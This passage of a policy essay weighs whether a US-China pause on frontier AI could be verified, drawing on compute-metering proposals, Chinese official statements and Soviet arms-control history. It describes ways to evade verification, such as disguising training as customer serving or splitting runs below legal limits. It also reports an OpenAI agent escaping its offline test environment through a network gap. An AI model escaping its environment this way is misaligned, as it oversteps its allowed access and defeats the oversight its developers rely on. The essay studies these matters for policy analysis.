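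IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Engineers would get hardware to experiment on, because a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. They would also build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify. In a proposed contest, teams would each run a small cluster under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. IFP admits that no contest would match what a hostile intelligence service could do.

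Under IFP's plan, American intelligence agencies would also learn to track foreign computing power on their own, because verification tools reveal nothing about a large data center that nobody has reported. Washington would use its AI dialogue with Beijing to discuss which technologies each side would accept and who would do the auditing. These talks may be more urgent than IFP allows, because China will not let a meter into its data centers if its engineers suspect the device is used for spying, however well it works. IFP concedes that American government involvement could make other governments trust the tools less, but it puts speed ahead of international support.

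### Whether today's tools are enough

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. IFP calls the technology immature and says that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on it. The companies building the tools hold views between these two. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips that reruns computations to check what the chips did. It also describes a test site, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Both companies would benefit if the field succeeds, and both projects are still small.

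Much of this disagreement comes from expecting the tools to do different jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but cites auditing experts who think the highest levels of assurance, which are designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. An inspector can confirm today that a hall full of chips is switched off, but it is much harder to confirm that a running hall is only serving customers, because an operator might disguise training so that its power use looks like ordinary service. IFP calls it an open question whether power meters would still detect training disguised this way.

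The Berkeley draft can rely on existing tools because its fallback is to switch chips off whenever inspectors are unsure. IFP wants limits narrow enough to let most AI work continue, and those need tools that don't exist yet. Some limits may never be checkable. One of IFP's examples is a rule that allows a certain kind of training only if the purpose is to make models safer, which would require inspectors to verify the developer's intent.

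## The case that the state's own interest makes restraint believable

Rivals can consider what a government would gain by keeping its word, even though inspectors can't observe its intent. Drivers trust strangers to stay on their own side of the road because a crash would hurt them both. A Chinese pause might be believable for a similar reason. On this view, the Chinese Communist Party cares most about keeping power, so it has reason to fear AI that nobody can control. If its leaders want a halt, they can impose one by decree.

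The harder version of the earlier game shows how strong that fear would have to be. In that version, racing alone was worth 5, mutual restraint 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Let c be the harm that Chinese leaders expect from building advanced AI themselves. Racing alone is then worth 5 − c to them, and mutual racing 2 − c. If c is more than 1, they would rather keep a mutual pause than cheat on it. If c is more than 2, they would hold back even if the United States raced.

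Outsiders can't measure c, so they have to infer it from what Chinese leaders say and do.

### What the leaders have said

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft treaty, collected many of the relevant statements in a July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI offers them as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, which is a weaker claim than that a Chinese pause would be believable.

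The most senior speaker is Xi, who opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, knew of no earlier time Xi had mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. In January he had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

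Arcesati also warned that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A model that reliably refused to discuss Tiananmen would be under control in the political sense, and building it would require no pause.

The rest of the speech favored speed. Xi urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity", praised the AI Plus Initiative, which promotes AI across the Chinese economy, and compared AI to a horse that should gallop fast and steadily. The only pledges with numbers, 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, would both spread AI. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that the Chinese company Moonshot timed the release of its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference and said it would be the world's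 largest open-source model.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos on January 21, 2025, that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, according to Cao (2025) in China Daily. In the official summary, posted by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai as *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he also said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition". This was the closest he came to restraint, and he did not define "excessive". His best-known image was of a driver who can't safely press the gas pedal without working brakes. It is a good argument for safety measures, but it presents them as a way to develop AI faster.

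Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest to discussing a pause. According to MIRI, he told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind should have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". But neither he nor the other officials promised to use that ability.

All three were speaking to foreigners, who have little power to hold them to what they said. Documents that Chinese officials read for instructions are somewhat better evidence, because a leadership that misleads its own bureaucracy may get policies it doesn't want. The readout of an April 2025 Politburo session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". A mid-November 2026 article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, saying that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*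 (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

Regulators have turned a little of this into rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea from a 2024 framework, which said future AI might copy itself and seek power, to May 2026 guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by agents, and say that users should keep the final decision. They do not limit how capable developers may make their next models.

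### The scientists and their institute

Some leading Chinese scientists have been much blunter. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said at the 2024 World AI Conference that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Of the three, MIRI records only Zeng as backing a pause.

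Xue and Zeng repeated their concerns in spring 2026 at a Capitol Hill panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, which the newsletter Pekingnology covered. They do not speak for the government. But these scientists have voiced such concerns for years and kept their posts, and Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, so the leadership at least tolerates their view.

All three helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in Paris in February 2025, though MIRI's memo incorrectly dates the launch to June. A document presented at the launch called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judge that the association's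 experts are sincerely worried, but that the government probably supports it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the order in its English name.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up article by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, was less positive. The association still had no staff or budget of its own. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing from a second round the following summer. None of the Chinese companies that signed a separate set of international commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

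Two contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* disagree about how far Chinese thinking on AI safety had moved by July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that regulators still worry mainly about politically sensitive content and that labs treat safety as a matter of compliance. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a major change in thinking and called Xi's remarks groundbreaking. Yet he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable evaluator, could legally demand access to a company's unreleased model. Both accounts could be right if the research community has changed faster than the regulators.

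Such statements should shift a rival's beliefs only slightly. Suppose a leadership that feared losing control would have a 90% chance of making them, and one that only wanted international standing would have a 60% chance. (These numbers are guesses.) A rival that was 20% confident the fear was real would then become 27% confident. Ten more speeches would add little, since a leadership that gave the first one only for standing would have the same reason to give the rest.

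### When fear is a reason to race

A leadership that fears AI may fear other countries' AI more than its own. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on September 13, 2026, listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. That is close to the fear the argument depends on. But The Straits Times reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His remedy was stronger AI security, and pausing China's own models would not remove a danger that comes from American ones.

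The game can include this second fear. Let d be the additional harm that Beijing expects if it holds back while the United States races, and let q be the probability, in Beijing's judgment, that the United States is really holding back. Restraint is then worth 4q − d(1 − q) to Beijing, and racing is worth 3q + 2 − c. Beijing should restrain itself only if

q ≥ (2 + d − c)/(1 + d).

With c at 1.5 and no fear of American AI, even odds that the Americans will pause are enough for Beijing to pause too. If d is 4, Beijing must be 90% sure that they will. The Party's self-interest could therefore sustain a mutual pause, but it gives little reason to believe in a Chinese pause while American labs carry on. Beijing's restraint would also depend on how far it trusts Washington.

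There is another problem, which I think advocates of this view underrate.

A party that fears uncontrolled AI could close the private labs and keep building AI in one that it controls, which would serve its hold on power at least as well as a halt. China's treatment of DeepSeek suggests this approach. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, provincial authorities reportedly screen the company's investors, and some employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. Graylin reports that the company is now partly state-owned. These measures increase the state's control over a leading lab without slowing its work.

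### Whether Beijing could make a halt stick

The best evidence that Beijing can stop an industry is the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, which no American president could have carried out by decree. Regulators suspended the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The government also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

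The crackdown also ended quickly. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. In late 2022 the economy was faltering and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind. The internet regulator still proposed very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, but scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final version that July was softer. A leading Chinese legal scholar titled an analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If the pattern holds, Beijing would be most likely to abandon a pause when it believed it was falling behind, which is also when it would be most tempted to run a secret program.

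An order from Beijing must also pass through local governments. Graylin reports that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A halt would hurt jobs, growth and innovation. Anhui province has iFlytek, a national AI champion, and Guizhou has built up cloud computing centers, so officials there would have reason to protect them. They could delay an inspection or help a lab write a reassuring report.

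Local officials did much the same during the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013. In the northern provinces of Hebei and Shandong, they underreported emissions, disabled air monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The episode supports both sides of the argument, because Beijing got its way, but only after it stopped relying on provincial reports.

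Companies could also resist. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on national regulators that are independent of politics and on licenses tied largely to training compute. Chinese regulators lack that independence, and they tend to enforce rules in bursts when the leadership demands it. Internal compliance departments may not help much. The retailer Pinduoduo shipped apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect excessive user data, and its own oversight bodies were too weak to stop it. An AI lab could train several models that each fell below the legal limit, combine them into a stronger one, and give the regulator paperwork that made every run look lawful.

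China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic design. Its regulators answer to Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside them under treaty. For AI, Beijing could combine central inspection teams with foreign inspectors and use the Party committees already inside many technology companies. The central teams would help catch a province that disobeyed Beijing, but not a secret program that Beijing had ordered.

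A leadership that truly wanted a halt would itself benefit from foreign inspectors, who might find what provincial officials were hiding from it. Admitting them would also be much stronger evidence of its intentions than another speech.

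## Chinese doubts about the slowdown and about American promises

Before it admitted inspectors, Beijing would want to know that the Americans were slowing down too. In the last example, a leadership that strongly feared American AI had to be 90% sure the Americans were slowing down before it would hold back. Chinese commentators doubt that the Americans proposing a slowdown want a fair one, and Washington's record gives them reason to wonder whether it would keep a deal.

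### Slowing down from in front

Amodei's September essay called for cooperation with China, but it also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the country and to crack down on smuggling. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, expected no American company to slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

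The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total AI computing output this year is 4% of Nvidia's. If both countries stopped training stronger models for two years but kept making chips, and American export controls stayed in place, Nvidia would add about 25 units of computing power for every one that Huawei added at that ratio. The gap between the two countries' models would stay the same while the gap in chips grew, so American companies would extend their lead once the pause ended. American skeptics have a similar worry, that China would use a pause to build chip factories. Limits on chip production would address both concerns.

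In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

In the Global Times, Qi explains American anxiety by citing Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But if the gap is that small, freezing it would do China little harm, at least in models. The complaint about chips is much stronger.

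A research center on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published a longer critique, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). It responds to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, 2026, which proposed that leading labs in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify what the others were doing. The critique points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic released two new models five days after the proposal. The Fudan researchers also complain that Anthropic was vague about how far it would slow its own work, and they cite analysts who think a pause would keep new competitors out.

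Little of this shows bad faith. Anthropic had proposed that everyone stop together, so releasing a model while nobody else had stopped did not contradict the proposal. The timing of the listing gives the company a motive to look responsible, but that has no bearing on whether a verified pause would be fair.

The US government order that followed probably did more to confirm Chinese suspicions. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to the two new models for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. The order came within about a week of an American company's proposal for international restraint, and it applied only to foreigners.

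### What is policy and what is commentary

None of these critics speaks for the Chinese government. The Global Times, whose editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", belongs to the Party's main newspaper group and often takes a harsher tone than the Foreign Ministry. Some of the experts it quotes are close to the government. Zhou Mi, who accused Americans of zero-sum thinking, works at an academy under the Commerce Ministry. But their interviews do not commit Beijing to anything.

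On September 14, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Instead of "fear-mongering", Xinhua's Chinese-language report uses a phrase meaning "threat narratives", which could refer to warnings about China as well as warnings about AI. Guo called for open and inclusive development but did not say whether China would join a mutual slowdown or accept inspections.

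China's Commerce Ministry may not have been discussing a slowdown at all when it spoke of American "technological hegemony". Stan describes the remark as a reply to Amodei, but the Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports a similar complaint, about an American AI "monopoly", as a reply to accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models.

The American rule of November 16 requires export licenses for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said it departed from the consensus between Xi and Trump and threatened countermeasures, according to Global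 Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified which understanding it meant, and the AI arrangements published after the September summit do not limit chip controls. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Washington broke its word, but it shows that Beijing links chip controls to whether American leaders can be relied on.

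Three days later in Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination with the United States against AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump's mixed signals that day gave Chinese officials grounds to read American intentions either way. He called for cooperation on "super intelligence" in the meeting, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry account cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of the technology and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust".

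### Openness about intentions

In nuclear diplomacy, China has officially argued for decades that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it does not publish how many warheads it has or where they are.

Weaker states have good reason to keep the size and location of their arsenals secret. Suppose a country has 50 missiles and its rival has several hundred accurate warheads. If the rival knows where all 50 are, it can aim several warheads at each and hope to destroy them in a single attack. It can't count on doing so if it is unsure of their number or locations. Equal disclosure is much less risky for the stronger country, because enough of its weapons would survive an attack.

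China made a related argument when the first Trump administration wanted it to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said in July 2020 that China would gladly join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at the time that the United States had 5,800 warheads and China 320.

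The same logic partly applies to chips as to missiles. The Berkeley draft treaty would require China to hand over a register of its chips and their locations. Any smuggled Nvidia chips on the list would help American officials find the smugglers. The list would also show the United States how short of computing power China was and where all its large data centers were, and the treaty allows the United States to bomb a data center as a last resort. An honest Chinese government might well refuse to hand over the register, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than many in Washington would take it to be.

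The doctrine is a poor basis for believing a pause, though, because it puts intentions, which a foreign government can't inspect, ahead of chips, which it can count. Chinese commentators don't apply it to Americans. They give little weight to Amodei's stated intentions and judge him by the chip controls he supports. That is a sensible way to judge a rival, and Americans can fairly judge Beijing the same way.

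### America's record of leaving agreements

The argument that American promises are no more reliable than Chinese ones rests largely on three agreements that the United States helped create and then left.

| Agreement | American exit | Stated reason | The other side's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), which limited defenses against long-range missiles | Notice in December 2001, effective June 2002 | The treaty prevented defenses against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states" | Washington did not base its exit on Russian cheating |
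| Iran nuclear deal (2015), which limited Iran's nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions | May 2018 | Key limits would expire, and the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region | International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Notice in February 2019, effective August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | Russia denied it, but NATO backed the American finding |

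The Iran deal is the most worrying of these for Beijing, which was a party to it. Iran accepted inspections, inspectors reported that it was complying, and the United States reimposed sanctions anyway. A Chinese official could conclude that passing inspections would not protect China from a new president who disliked the terms.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is harder to use against Washington. Fudan's researchers note that Anthropic had cited it as evidence that states can verify arms limits. The United States left because it believed that Russia, a fairly closed state, was cheating, although American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. American skeptics can therefore cite the treaty as readily as Chinese skeptics can.

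The Senate had approved the two Cold War agreements, and each lasted about 30 years before a later president withdrew. The Iran deal rested on the president's authority alone and lasted less than three years. A pause based only on an understanding between Trump and Xi would look more like the Iran deal, so Beijing would be right to discount it.

All three exits were also public, and a state that leaves openly does less damage than one that cheats in secret. If an American president announced that the labs were restarting, China could restart its own the same day. A rival that would find out early needs less confidence in the promise, as in the first example. Early discovery would help China less if American companies had been stockpiling chips during the pause, so the complaint about export controls strengthens the complaint about broken treaties.

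### Whether democracies keep their promises better

Three famous cases are too few to show whether democracies are generally less reliable. Political scientists have tested the question on military alliances, which provide many recorded promises, and reached conflicting answers.

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to their allies' aid in conflicts. They argue that power in a democracy passes between groups with different preferences, so the people asked to honor a promise may not be the ones who wanted it. Voters may also object to the burdens of a war that an earlier government promised to join.

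Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether states broke off alliances early. They recorded when a new leader took office and whether that leader depended on different groups in society from the previous one. A change in those groups made a non-democracy more likely to abandon an alliance. It made little difference in democracies, perhaps because their institutions make policy harder to reverse.

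These findings are less contradictory than they look, since a government can stay in an alliance for decades and still fail to fight when war comes. Both studies measured public failures, such as not sending troops, while a lab might be able to keep training in secret. So neither study bears on secret cheating, which is what people fear most from a closed state. They are more useful for judging whether a pause would last. If Leeds and colleagues are right, a Chinese pause would be most at risk when Xi is succeeded, especially if the next leader relies on a different coalition. The Iran deal shows that an American election can create the same risk, whatever democracies do on average.

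States of all kinds often break their promises. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, found that states honored their wartime commitments about half the time between 1816 and 2003, and only 22% of the time after 1945. These figures understate how useful such promises are, because alliances that deter an attack are never tested in war. Still, they give a government little reason to assume that any rival will keep a burdensome promise just because it signed one.

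### How visible an American pause would be

In a small example from September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This was the company's second pause in response to agents escaping their test environments (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

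Almost everything the public knows about this pause comes from OpenAI. A Chinese analyst watching by satellite would probably have learned nothing, because the company's data centers would have kept drawing power to serve customers. OpenAI's account of the escape is fairly believable, since a company would hardly invent a story in which its own safeguards failed. Its account of the pause is less believable, because pausing made the company look responsible.

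Some people could test the story, however. Employees can talk to reporters, and state attorneys general investigating the company can demand its records. Fudan's researchers mention that OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which would give future shareholders grounds to sue over false statements. These checks are slow. For the earlier hypothetical secret known to 2,000 people, the chance of a leak is about 3% within 11 days and 63% within a year. Beijing could not have relied on American openness to check such a short pause while it was happening, but it could get real evidence about one that lasted for years.

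That evidence would come mostly from commercial labs. Fudan's researchers argue that American AI is moving into classified settings, citing the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements cover the use of AI on classified networks, not the training of new models, so they don't show that a secret American lab exists. If there were one, it would be nearly as hard to find as a Chinese one.

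So the suspicion is only partly about closed states. Any rival might leave a deal when its leaders or interests change, as the United States has done repeatedly, or run a secret military program. In a closed state, ordinary companies can also break a pause with little risk of exposure, so foreign inspectors would have more to do in Chinese commercial labs than in American ones. But Beijing would have as much reason to ask for access to the Pentagon's data centers as Washington would to ask for access to the Chinese army's.

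## What Soviet arms control showed about checking a closed state

The United States once faced much the same problem with Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had no free press, closed whole cities to foreigners and, until the mid-1980s, refused to let American inspectors near its weapons. The two governments still limited some of those weapons, checking compliance first with satellite photographs and later with inspectors.

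### Counting silos from orbit

On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, both silos on land and tubes on submarines, for five years. American officials had put a lot of research into limits they could verify without entering Soviet territory, according to the State Department history in the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

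The United States and the Soviet Union settled on checking compliance by national technical means, mainly satellites. Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, printed in *SALT I* (1972), each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. Neither side could blind a satellite or cover a new silo, but the agreement didn't require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof.

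The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo takes many months to dig and cannot be moved, whereas a missile can be stored in a warehouse. Some missiles carried several warheads under the nose cone, and satellite photographs could not show how many were inside. The agreement let both sides modernize their missiles, and both put more warheads on each one. A country with 1,000 silos could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking any rule. The launcher count remained easy to verify but became a steadily worse measure of the danger.

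### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Satellites also exposed the clearest Soviet violation. A US document published by the Office of the Historian quotes Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country and facing outward. A radar on the border can warn of an attack, but a large one deep inside the country might also help guide a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty was meant to prevent. In 1983 American analysts found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia.

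Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Satellite photographs showed the radar's location and orientation, but not its purpose. A 1985 US government report suggested that Moscow might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. In a June 1986 assessment that was not public until 2000, the CIA instead judged that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet warning system, and that its builders had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transportation. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, a collection of Kremlin documents with commentary, considers the CIA's account accurate.

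Soviet officials knew they were breaking the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defense for the Party's Central Committee, acknowledged it in an internal memo in December 1986. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to bring American members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement.

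Six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed trading the radar for American concessions on radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow said also broke the treaty, in a memo of November 21, 1987 (the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*). As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar without repeating its demands about the American ones, but still called it a space tracker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, and said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because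 Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier.

American analysts found the violation in one set of photographs, and though the admission took six years, they didn't need it to protect their country. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. The satellites met that standard. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), a critique of the government's later compliance report by Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls the radar a clear-cut violation with no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

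But the Soviets kept building for about four years after the Americans found the site. Ruhle, a NATO official, credits steady Western pressure for the eventual admission. The July 1988 offer did come soon after American officials recommended declaring the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify leaving the treaty. But the United States had been complaining since 1983, and the Soviets conceded nothing until Gorbachev's government had begun to open up.

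### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests

The closest precedent for a one-sided AI pause is the halt to all Soviet nuclear tests that Gorbachev began on August 6, 1985. He first declared it for five months and invited the United States to join. The United States declined, but he extended the halt several times, and it lasted almost 19 months.

The White House gave its reasons for not joining the Soviet test moratorium in a statement of December 19, 1985, now in the Reagan Library. The Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, announcing the resumption only the day before it began. A series that large takes months to plan, so Soviet laboratories must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The White House also wanted better verification, and said that a country relying on nuclear weapons had to keep testing them.

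The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* criticized the timing, arguing that Gorbachev had stopped testing only after finishing his tests for 1985 and so gave up little in the first five months. Reagan said the United States could join a ban after it caught up with Moscow in modern weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. According to FBIS (1986), American government analysts who followed foreign broadcasts thought Gorbachev's August 1986 extension of the test halt was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West.

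Better verification would have answered only some of this. In early December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if Washington joined the halt. Time reported that the offer had made the administration start listening, but the administration still refused to join. The State Department said in August 1986 that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. In the terms of the earlier game, the administration preferred testing to mutual restraint, and evidence about Soviet conduct would not have changed that.

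There was good evidence that the halt was real, most of it from outside the country. Underground explosions send waves through the earth that seismometers can detect thousands of kilometers away. On July 11, 1985, shortly before the halt, instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test 3,800 km away with a yield of a quarter of a kiloton, compared with about 13 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

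Identifying a small explosion is harder than detecting it, especially if the tester tries to hide it. A bomb set off inside a large underground cavity can produce a signal 70 times weaker than normal at low frequencies. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sorts tests by size:

| Size of test | How well outsiders could monitor it |
|---|---|
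| Above 10 kilotons | With high confidence, using stations outside the Soviet Union and other national means |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Only with stations throughout the Soviet Union and rules against muffling; most experts thought about 5 kilotons achievable |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Not reliably with the technology of the time, if the tester muffled the explosion |

One scare during the halt showed that an ambiguous signal can take time to identify. On August 1, 1986, something shook the ground near the Soviet test sites on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Data from stations in the region were not enough to identify the cause, but Smith reported in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. Until then, a government looking for a reason to accuse Moscow of breaking the halt could have pointed to the event.

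### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By then Americans were recording seismic data inside the Soviet Union. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had proposed that scientists from both countries set up seismic stations around each other's main test sites. The group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences within a week and raised about $1 million within three weeks. The first station opened on July 9 at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 km from the Semipalatinsk test site.

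The Soviet military strongly opposed this. Velikhov, who arranged the project on the Soviet side, had to agree that the instruments would be shut off if testing resumed. Moscow had warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on February 3, and Moscow set off its own first explosion on February 26. After that, a military official flew to each station a few days before every Soviet test to seal the instruments. In April, Cochran told a meeting of physicists that the instruments had been out of action about half the time in the first weeks (*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987).

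The American government was obstructive too. It limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and kept them away from the matching stations in Nevada and California unless they first watched an American nuclear test. The administration wanted Moscow to accept a different measuring technique, and Cochran thought it was using the visitors for propaganda. He was appalled that American scientists had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States.

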